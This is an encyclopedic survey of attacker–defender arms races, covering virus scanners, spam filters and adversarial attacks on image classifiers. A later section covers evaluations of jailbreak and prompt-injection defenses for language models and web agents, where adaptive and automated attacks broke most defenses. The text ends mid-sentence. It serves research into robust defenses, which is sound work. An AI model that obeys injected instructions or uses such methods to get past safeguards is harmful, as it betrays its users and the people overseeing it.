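# Red Queen arms races in computer security and adversarial machine learning

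## The Red Queen race in computer viruses and spam

A Red Queen race is a contest in which each side must keep adapting just to hold its position. People in computer security borrowed the name from evolutionary biology to describe the contests between virus writers and antivirus companies and between spammers and mail filters, and later attacks on machine learning in general. In *Information Security as an Evolutionary Arms Race* (2009), a call for research collaborators, Shostack + Friends asked whether defenders organized as bureaucracies can keep up with attackers organized as a decentralized black market.

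The term "Red Queen race" comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871). Alice and the Red Queen run until Alice is exhausted, but they are still under the tree where they started. The Queen explains that in her country "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place."

The American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen took up the line in 1973 to explain a puzzle in the fossil record, as Solé (2022) describes in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*. Van Valen found that, within a given group of organisms, old species died out at the same rate as young ones. If N₀ species start out together, N₀e^(−δt) remain after time t, where δ is the constant extinction rate. This is odd because, if adaptation improves species, old ones should be safer than new ones. Van Valen argued that a species' environment consists largely of other species,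 which are also evolving. A faster predator makes life worse for its prey until the prey gets faster too, so species keep improving without becoming safer.

Paleontologists soon disputed the constant rate, and Solé adds that changes in climate and geology may matter more than rivals do over long periods. The analogy in computer security needs only the mechanism. It also implies that a better virus scanner doesn't by itself show that defenders are gaining, since viruses may have improved as much.

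### Escalation and cycling

*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two forms of this kind of race, escalation and cycling. In escalation, both sides push a trait further in the same direction, as when newts become more poisonous and snakes more resistant to the poison. In cycling, parasites adapt to the most common type of host, rare types then do well and become common, and the parasites adapt to those in turn, so old types keep coming back. The paper also describes a chase, in which the victim escapes in a new direction and the exploiter follows.

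A single race can change from escalation to cycling. In an experiment with bacteria and a virus that infects them, resistance and infectivity rose together until resistance became too harmful to the bacteria. A race can also end in a stable balance or in the extinction of one side. Some biologists use "Red Queen" only for cycling and call escalation an "arms race", as *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* does. Security writers tend to use the two terms interchangeably.

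Old defenses become useless when an arms race escalates, but they are worth keeping when it cycles.

### Viruses and scanners

The early history of computer viruses looks mostly like escalation. Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, described it from the defenders' side in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997). By November 1996 there were more than 10,000 viruses for the DOS operating system, up from a handful six years earlier.

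The first computer viruses attached identical copies of themselves to one program after another. An analyst would pick out a signature for each virus, a run of bytes found in every copy and nowhere else, and the scanner searched program files for it. This worked well but was slow because the scanner had to look for hundreds of signatures on machines that ran at 4.77 megahertz. To speed up scanning, antivirus programmers studied where viruses sat in files. Most were at the very start or end and took up less than 4 kilobytes, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Later scanners began at the first instruction the program would run and followed its jumps from there.

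Virus writers responded to signature scanning with encryption. An encrypted virus consists of a scrambled body and a short routine that unscrambles it when the program runs. Most such viruses use a new key for each infection, so the body looks different every time, but the decryption routine stays the same. Analysts therefore took their signatures from the routine instead. Because the routines were short, the signatures were too, and a short signature is more likely to turn up by chance in an innocent program. This led to false alarms, and then to the extra work of a second check, in which the scanner tried to decrypt the body and examine it.

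Polymorphic viruses also did away with the fixed decryption routine. Each carries a "mutation engine" that writes a new one for every infection, using different instructions to do the same job. The more elaborate engines could produce billions of billions of billions of variants, far too many to detect by signature. For a while antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program by hand for each difficult virus. These programs took trained analysts a long time to write and often slowed the scanner badly. They also brought back false alarms, because a routine that can take almost any form is hard to tell from ordinary code.

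Generic decryption gave scanners a better way to detect polymorphic viruses. The scanner runs the suspect program in a simulated computer, where it can do no damage. A polymorphic virus has to decrypt its own body before it can do anything, and the decrypted body is the same in every copy, so the scanner can then search the simulated memory for a conventional signature. This reduced false alarms and reversed the balance of effort. A virus writer might spend weeks or months on a mutation engine, but an analyst could now deal with the result in minutes or hours.

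The remaining problem was speed. Most files are clean, so the scanner needs a rule for when to stop simulating a program. Five minutes of simulation per program would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but no user would tolerate the wait. Stopping after fifteen instructions would miss any virus that pads its decryption routine with instructions that do nothing. Nachenberg also pointed out that, with no more effort than before, virus writers could exploit differences between processors. A virus might decrypt itself only on an older processor model than the one the scanner simulates, and simulating every file on 20 processor types would make the product unusable.

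Nachenberg concluded that the battle against polymorphic viruses was "under control" but that the war was far from won. As a Symantec engineer, he had reasons to think well of generic decryption, but he openly describes what it misses, and the explanation of why it worked does not depend on trusting the company. At each step, defenders looked for something the attacker could not change without breaking the virus. Generic decryption worked best because an encrypted virus must decrypt itself to run.

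### Spam and retraining

Spam filters faced the same trouble with statistics in place of signatures. A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, in this case spam and legitimate mail. In the early 2000s the most popular kind was the naive Bayes filter, which gives each word w a weight:

weight(w) = log [ P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) ]

The filter gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Spammers could therefore lower the total by misspelling words with positive weights ("vi@gra") or adding words with negative ones.

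Suppose a spam filter gives "pills" a weight of +3, "free" +2, and "meeting" and "agenda" −1.5 each, and blocks any message that scores above 3. An offer of free pills scores 5 and is blocked. The spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda", which lowers the score to 2, and the message gets through. The defender then retrains the filter on recent mail, where the two added words are now as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The ratio in the formula is therefore 1, and their weights fall to zero.

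| Words in the message | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| free, pills | 5 (blocked) | 5 (blocked) |
| free, pills, meeting, agenda | 2 (delivered) | 5 (blocked) |
| free, invoice, meeting, agenda (from a colleague) | 1 (delivered) | 4 (blocked) |

The filter blocks the spam again, but it also blocks the colleague's message, which had depended on the same harmless words to get through. Raising the threshold to 4.5 would let in the colleague's message, but also spam about free invoices.

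Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Adding random dictionary words to a spam message made it look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in Reuters news articles and rare in spam worked much better, and adding 112 of them got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed only 29 words, after about 62,000 tests.

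Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Word lists from test messages reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes caught by 63 to 87 percent, but after one round of retraining on such messages it caught as much as before. They compared filters at a fixed rate of lost legitimate mail, so the drawback in the invented example hardly showed up in their experiment. A filter with 290,000 features can presumably spare a thousand of them. The drawback does appear in other settings. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) covers a test in which words planted by spammers left a filter biased toward calling mail spam, so it lost more legitimate messages. Lowd and Meek called their retraining results preliminary. The remedy also depends on defenders retraining faster than spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)"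 is possible.

In 2005, spammers also began to evade text filters by putting the sales pitch inside an attached image (Biggio and Roli, 2017, *Wild Patterns*). Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep spam programs out. Defenders moved on to classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam has since declined, though spammers kept finding other tricks. Biologists would call this a chase, in which each change of direction made part of the earlier work irrelevant.

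### A filter that expects the spammer

In all these episodes, the defender waited for the attack and then repaired the damage. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game to ask whether a filter could anticipate the spammer's response. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, and a message that gets through earns a fixed reward. The spammer's best strategy is to find the cheapest set of changes that gets the message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and to make them if they cost less than the reward.

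The defender can work out the same move. When a message x′ arrives, the new filter asks how likely it is that a spammer produced x′ by disguising something else:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x that the spammer would send as x′

This sum includes x′ itself only if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. The filter then compares that probability with the chance that an honest person wrote x′.

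Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. Without any attack, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words per message, naive Bayes missed all 481. The filter designed to account for these additions missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. The disguises helped it a little because a clever spammer rarely sends plain spam, so a message that looks like plain spam is more likely to be legitimate. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed 408 spam messages and the new filter missed 164.

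When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue past one round, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. Good words that spammers used heavily stopped being good, so the spammers dropped them, which made them good again. A few lines of arithmetic were enough to produce this cycling. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the game always has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. But to compute it, both players would need exact probabilities for every possible message, which nobody has.

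Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that the game assumes an attacker with perfect knowledge of the filter, which real spammers seldom have. In their paper on good words, they added that the game also assumes this attacker doesn't know the filter has been adjusted. The combination is odd, and the second assumption makes the defense look stronger than it is.

Keeping a spam filter secret protects it less than one might hope. Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who has to learn about the filter by trial and error. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and changes words one at a time until the filter's decision changes. This produces two nearly identical messages, one blocked and one passed, which the attacker can use to test the effect of other words. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguise needed at most 17 percent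 more word changes than the best possible one, and it never needed more than 50 percent extra. The attacker failed to find a starting pair in 16 percent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 percent against the other filter. The attack also took many test messages, with medians from 9,000 to 261,000 depending on the filter and the word list, so secrecy gave the defender some delay. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter is still useful after the filter is retrained.

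Biggio and Roli distinguish between reactive and proactive arms races. In a reactive race, the attacker studies the defense and devises an attack, then the designer studies the attack and devises a countermeasure. In a proactive race, the designer plays both parts before release by listing plausible threats, simulating them, fixing what breaks, and repeating the process. Biggio and Roli recommend the proactive race because reaction cannot prevent an attack that nobody has seen before. The filter of Dalvi and colleagues is an early example of the proactive approach, and it also shows the limits of anticipating attacks. It was designed to handle added words and synonyms, but not spam sent as a picture.

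### How far the biology carries over

Nachenberg had already noticed that the word "mutation" is misleading for computer viruses. A computer virus that copied itself with random errors would usually just crash the host program and reveal itself. Biological viruses can survive even if most of their offspring fail, because there are so many of them. Polymorphic viruses do not mutate in that sense, since a programmer designed the engine so that every variant works. Dalvi and colleagues likewise considered evolutionary game theory and found that its assumptions fit badly. These include an infinite population of players who meet at random and reproduce in proportion to their winnings.

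The larger difference is that people can plan. Evans (2004), in *What Biology Can (and Can’t) Teach us about Security*, pointed out that evolution can take millions of years to solve a known security problem, and warned that such differences make nature's methods hard to transfer. Goals also differ. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, note that natural selection favors parasites that reproduce, while people who attack computers may want money, secrets or the collapse of a government. Even so, Schrom and colleagues think engineering and evolution may behave more alike than most observers expect.

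The Red Queen analogy may fit the day-to-day pattern, which the history of spam closely resembles, but it doesn't show that the race must go on forever. Some biological races end, and human defenders, unlike prey animals, can redesign a system so that a whole class of attack stops working. Planning helps attackers too. Judging whether a particular defense will last therefore requires examining that defense rather than relying on the biology.

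### The vocabulary of attacks on classifiers

Since 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues fooled image-recognition networks with changes too small to see, most research on these races has dealt with neural networks. Biggio and Roli argue that the field is older and count the doctored spam of 2004 among its first cases. Researchers use the same few terms to describe attacks on spam filters and neural networks.

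An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, such as the free-pills message with "meeting" and "agenda" added. Researchers choose a *perturbation bound*, written ε, which is the largest change they assume the attacker is allowed to make. For images, it often limits the change to each pixel i, so that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε. In the spam experiment, the bound was 20 added words.

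Attackers usually find a good change within the bound by following the *gradient*, the list of rates at which the classifier's score moves when each part of the input changes a little. For the invented spam filter, the gradient is the list of weights, and the spammer picks the words that lower the score most. A neural network has no such list to read off, but anyone with a copy of the network can compute the gradient for a given picture, nudge every pixel in the direction that pushes the network toward a mistake, and repeat.

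A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can change. Claims about security mean little without one. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows everything about the model and its defense, including the trained weights. Biggio and Roli recommend assuming this to test the worst case, even though few real attackers know that much.

An attacker designs an *adaptive attack* after the defense is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. An attack is not adaptive if the attacker knows everything about the defense but still runs a standard method against it. The simulated spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 work knew every weight in the original filter and optimized against that filter, but a different, improved filter classified the messages. They left the adaptive version, a spammer who computes the best response to the improved filter, for future work.

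## The case that defenses are temporary: image classifiers and language models

The adaptive attack that Dalvi and colleagues left for future work has become the standard test of a defense, and few defenses have passed it. People who think defenses are always temporary cite this record and offer an explanation for it.

The argument starts from an asymmetry that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) noted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*: one working attack shows that a defense fails, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Suppose a defense has 20 independent weak points and its designers have a 95 percent chance of closing each one. The chance that they close all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so a persistent attacker would get in nearly two times out of three.

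Defenders are also at a disadvantage because they must commit to a defense before attackers study it and choose an attack to suit. They can test it first, but only against attacks they can think of. In a talk on their paper, Athalye and colleagues quoted the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's observation that anyone can create an algorithm that they themselves can't break.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, draws on Ross Anderson's work on the economics of security to add that attackers concentrate on the weakest point and move elsewhere once someone patches it. Li infers that any fixed defense will become obsolete, but that conclusion is too strong. The asymmetry between attackers and defenders explains why a hole is likely to survive and hard to rule out, but only a working attack shows that a particular defense has one.

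### Defenses that hid the gradient

The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 13 papers on defenses. Athalye and colleagues attacked the nine defenses that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no proof. The claims held up for two of them, including one that they added after their first preprint.

The usual gradient search against an image classifier repeats this step:

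x_next = clip( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and ∇L is its gradient. The step size is α, and the clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps.

This search works only if the gradient is informative. In seven of the nine defenses it wasn't, even though some pictures within the bound still fooled the network. Athalye and colleagues called this property *obfuscated gradients*. They described three kinds and found a way around each.

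*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, usually because some step in the defense isn't smooth. One defense compressed each picture as a JPEG file before classifying it, which involves rounding and so has no useful gradient. Because a compressed picture looks almost the same as the original, the attacker can run the real defense forward to get the network's answer, then treat the compression as if it did nothing when working backward to compute the gradient. If the defense computes f(g(x)) and g(x) ≈ x, this method, called *backward pass differentiable approximation*, uses the gradient of f at g(x). The gradient is only approximate, so the attack needs more steps.

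*Stochastic gradients* come from defenses that add randomness, such as one that resized and padded each picture at random. The gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages over many draws t₁, …, tₙ:

∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

The paper that introduced the resizing defense called an attack over so many random choices "computationally impossible". The strongest attack in that paper left the classifier at 32.8 percent accuracy, but an attack that averaged over the random choices reduced accuracy to zero. Averaging over ten random draws per step was enough to defeat another randomized defense.

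*Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a defense puts the picture through a long chain of computations, such as a loop that repeatedly cleans it up. Each pass multiplies the gradient by another factor. With a factor of 0.5, less than a million-billionth of the gradient is left after 50 passes. A factor of 1.5 makes it more than 600 million times larger. The attacker can get around this with a change of variables, writing the picture as x = h(z), where h produces only pictures that the cleaning loop g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then leave the loop out of the calculation and search over z.

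### A worked case: thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding is an example of shattered gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a row of digits that fills up like a thermometer. This was meant to stop the network from responding to pixels in a nearly linear way. With ten levels, digit k is 1 if the pixel value exceeds k/10 and 0 otherwise. A pixel of 0.66 exceeds 0.6 but not 0.7, so it becomes 1111110000.

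If the attacker nudges the pixel to 0.67, the code stays the same and so does the loss. The gradient is therefore zero, and the usual search can't tell which way to change the pixel. Small changes can still cause errors, because a pixel of 0.69 only has to reach 0.71 to switch on a seventh digit, and these tests allowed changes of up to 0.031.

For the backward pass, the attacker swaps in a smooth stand-in for each digit:

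stand-in for digit k = min( max(x − k/10, 0), 1 )

For a pixel value of 0.66, the ten stand-ins are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The first six rise and fall with the pixel, so the gradient is no longer zero. Rounding all ten up gives back 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues write "floor" here, which would round all ten down to zero, but their definition needs a ceiling. The error doesn't affect the attack, because the gradient comes from the stand-ins.

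The designers tested their defense on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes. They reported 50 percent accuracy under their own attack, but an attack using the stand-in reduced that to zero. They also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model trains on new attacks generated against it as it learns. For this version they reported 80 percent robust accuracy, the share of pictures classified correctly under the strongest attack tried. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone kept 47 percent, so adding the encoding made the model easier to fool. The designers had trained the model against their own attack, which was too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

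The table gives the results for all nine defenses, each without added adversarial training. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The rows aren't comparable because the images and bounds differ.

| Defense | Obfuscated gradients | Pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations (JPEG and others) | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
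| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

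Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partially circumvented. Defense-GAN replaces each picture with a similar one made by an image-generating network. Because these replacements are imprecise, an attack that would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN failed against the real one. A cruder attack worked only 45 percent of the time. Cascade adversarial training held up mainly because its designers had claimed only 16 percent accuracy against attacks that could change a picture by at most half the usual limit.

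Designers can look for obfuscated gradients themselves. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One large step along the gradient works better than many small ones.
- Attackers who can't see the model do better than white-box attackers, who know strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling within the bound finds errors that the gradient search missed.
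- A larger bound doesn't raise the attacker's success rate.

The thermometer designers' own results showed one of these signs. Adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67 percent, while their white-box attack cut it only to 80 percent.

### Detectors in 2017, better-tested defenses in 2020

A year earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples so that a system could reject them. Six were much weaker than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. On CIFAR-10, one method that scored how natural an image was gave the adversarial version a better score than the original 80 percent of the time.

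None of the ten detection methods worked against an attacker who knew how they operated. One method retrained the network to assign adversarial examples to an extra class, and on handwritten digits it caught 98.5 percent of attacks by someone unaware of that class. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than the original network required.

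Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner attacked, the hardest to beat ran each picture through the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged the picture if the answers varied. Their first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60 percent of the altered pictures. They then required each picture to fool many fixed copies of the network at once, and this succeeded 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large as without the defense, but they were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten methods they had not completely broken.

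By 2020 nearly all designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defenses, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defenses they selected from leading conferences for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Designers from 12 of the 13 papers confirmed the results. A common mistake was reusing an attack that had beaten an older defense without adapting it to the new one.

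One of the 13 defenses, which used a separate detector for each class, seemed so well tested that Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. But its designers had attacked it by trying to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, when fooling one detector was enough. Targeting one class at a time cut robust accuracy from 30 to 11 percent in one version of the defense and from 55 to 37 percent in the other. Another defense deleted random pixels and reconstructed the picture. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 50 percent accuracy under its designers' attack, but only 32 percent once Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the randomness. Adversarial training alone keeps more than 40 percent, so here too the added defense made the model less robust.

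The 2020 results are better evidence than the earlier ones that defenses are temporary, because these designers had heeded the warnings and their defenses were broken anyway. Tramèr and colleagues also stated an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. Surviving the attacks that broke earlier defenses is therefore weak evidence that a new defense is robust. As of May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still found no defense that scales well, comes with guarantees and works in practice against the range of attacks that deployed systems face.

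### The same pattern in language models

With language models, researchers went back to testing defenses against fixed attacks. Some of these defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model past its maker's restrictions. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that it will follow them instead of the user's. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most designers tested only against old collections of attack texts or ran generic attack programs with little computing power, and that this was worse than the way image classifier defenses were tested a decade earlier.

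Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses of four types: added instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. For each defense, they picked whichever of several general search methods seemed most promising, adapted it, and gave it ample computing power. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got above 90 percent against most of the defenses. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. The most effective filter still let through 71 percent of attacks. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

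One result shows how much an attacker gains by moving second and knowing the defense. Against a defense that compares two runs of the model, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without details of how the defense worked and 95 percent of the time with them, so most of its success didn't depend on inside knowledge. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so their figures show that attackers can break these defenses but not how much computing power they would need.

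Adaptive attacks can now be automated for prompt injection, although Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that nobody could automate them because each one has to fit its defense. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that uses a language model to revise its attempts, based only on whether each one worked. On one model, five defenses had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, and the automated attacker got past four of them. One of the four, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack, let through 28 percent of the automated ones. The attacker did not get past the fifth defense, Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take.

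In a separate test, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked responses before they reached the user, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The defenses only had to protect a few planted secrets, which presumably made it easy to know what the filter should look for.

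The newest results concern web agents, AI systems that click and type on websites for a user. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average, both against agents that see only screenshots and against agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and links. Adaptation explains only part of this, because most of the defenses barely helped against fixed attacks, which already succeeded 78 and 81 percent of the time. Adaptation made the clearest difference against SnapGuard, a detector that held fixed attacks to 15.9 percent on one kind of agent but let through 80.6 percent after the attacker adapted.

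Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. Successful attacks fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from about 1 percent to 39 percent for one kind of agent and 77 percent for the other. The comparison used a fixed set of attack pages rather than a fresh attack on the retrained detector, so it doesn't show whether the detector would stop new attacks.

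Defenders have gained some ground. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. Attacks written by people in a public contest now succeed less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But teams of AI agents searching together still found injections that worked on models that had seemed robust. Every target resisted less well when the attacking model was more capable. The planted instructions asked for harmless, irrelevant actions, which a model may resist less than harmful ones, and the Gemini models ran without their outside protections. Even so, this looks very much like a Red Queen race, because models are improving on both sides and defenders have no safe lead.

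### Weak tests or weak defenses?

The studies of 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2025 covered 44 defenses, and the attackers broke or weakened 42. One reply is that this shows how poorly people test defenses, not that defense is impossible, and the attackers largely agree. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defenses they studied, blamed the way designers had tested them, and said that some of the underlying ideas may still have merit. Nasr and colleagues also wanted better evaluation, hoping it would lead to defenses that work. Image defenses may also be unusually easy to break. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break such defenses unaided, people generally consider them much easier to break than traditional security systems.

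The reply is correct that no number of broken defenses proves a robust one impossible. But that is less reassuring to anyone who has to rely on a defense today, because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, tests that fail to break a defense do not prove it robust. A defense backed only by its designers' tests is therefore provisional, and most such defenses in these studies were broken in the next serious attempt.

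The exceptions didn't depend on recognizing known attacks. Adversarial training trains the model on attacks generated against it during training, and Athalye and colleagues said they could not break it at all within its stated bound. Progent and the filter in program code limit what an attack can do after it has fooled the model.

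## The case that robustness can last: robust training, proofs and secure design

People who think defenses can last build on these exceptions and on defenses that come with a mathematical proof.

### Adversarial training

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Ordinary training chooses the network's weights, θ, to make the average loss on the training pictures small. Madry and colleagues instead minimized the loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make:

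min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change, which can alter each value in the picture by at most ε. The attacker picks δ to raise the loss and the trainer picks θ to lower it.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with the same gradient search that attackers use. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) sets ε to 8/255. The search starts at a random point within the bound and takes ten steps of 2/255. The steps add up to 20/255 and the bound is 16/255 from edge to edge, so the search can reach any point in it. The network then learns to give the altered picture its correct label, and the next search runs against the updated network.

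The result is only as good as the search, as the failure of thermometer encoding showed. Madry and colleagues checked their search by starting it from many random points. Nearly all the runs ended at about the same loss, which suggests that the search wasn't missing pictures with a much higher loss.

Eight years of better attacks have lowered their model's measured robustness by only about three points. It kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it in 2018. RobustBench, a public ranking that runs a standard set of four attacks (together called AutoAttack) on every model and also records any stronger result, now lists it at 44 percent.

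A model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench in April 2026, with a robust accuracy of 73.7 percent. It was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June. The runner-up adds a processing step to the same model, and it scored 75.3 percent under the standard attacks. An adaptive attack that approximated the gradient of the added step cut that score to 73.1 percent, slightly below the original model's.

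Robust models are somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. The leading robust model misclassifies 6.3 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, while the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. On average, the robust models were 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models trailed the best ordinary model by an average of 13 points.

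Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step search makes each training step take nine times as much computing. Their best model needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million synthetic pictures, for a task whose data set has 60,000. From smaller training runs, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent however much computing anyone used. Matching human performance with the methods of 2024 would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of that time.

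Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. In a small study, people also matched the original label on only about 90 percent of the attacked pictures, because the attack had changed the rest so much that the label no longer fit.

A bigger objection is that 73.7 percent is too low for security. If about a quarter of pictures are vulnerable and an attacker can choose any of them, trying ten gives a 95 percent chance that at least one works. A stable failure rate is useful to a designer who can limit attempts or catch errors some other way, but it doesn't keep out an attacker who can keep trying.

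### Repeated training against malware

Adversarial training may do better where attackers have fewer options. A malware author can't change a program freely, because it still has to run. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) trained detectors by bilevel optimization, in which one optimization problem is nested inside another, as in the formula above. Their attacker was a program that learned by trial and error which harmless edits, such as renaming sections of a file or appending content from legitimate software, would get malware past the detector. After each round, they retrained the detector on every successful disguise so far and ran the attacker against the new version.

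The table shows how much malware from each of three families evaded detection.

| Malware family | Ordinary training | One round of retraining | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round may not be enough. For DCRat, the attacker found 155 new disguises in each of three rounds, and then no more. Accuracy on unaltered files didn't fall, and for Strab it rose from 90 to 98 percent.

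These percentages fit test sets of only about 50 malicious programs per family, so 1.89 percent is one program out of 53. If none of 50 programs evades detection, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Jurečková and colleagues also tested each detector against the same attack program they had used to train it, and tried only random forests, which are classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. The study is decent evidence that repeated rounds beat a single round, but a malware author with a different set of edits could still evade the detectors.

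### Proof by adding noise

A certified defense avoids this problem for changes to the input within a stated bound. It comes with a proof that no such change alters the output, so no future attack within that bound can work either. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, in the form Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave it in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to each. It then classifies every copy and returns the most common answer.

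Randomized smoothing resembles the randomized defenses that Athalye and colleagues beat by averaging over the random choices, but it uses that average as its answer. Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on how fast the average can change as the input changes.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d too. For a small d the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case, the two probabilities become:

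most common answer: Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)
runner-up: Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ)

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer can't change until the two probabilities are equal, which happens at the distance

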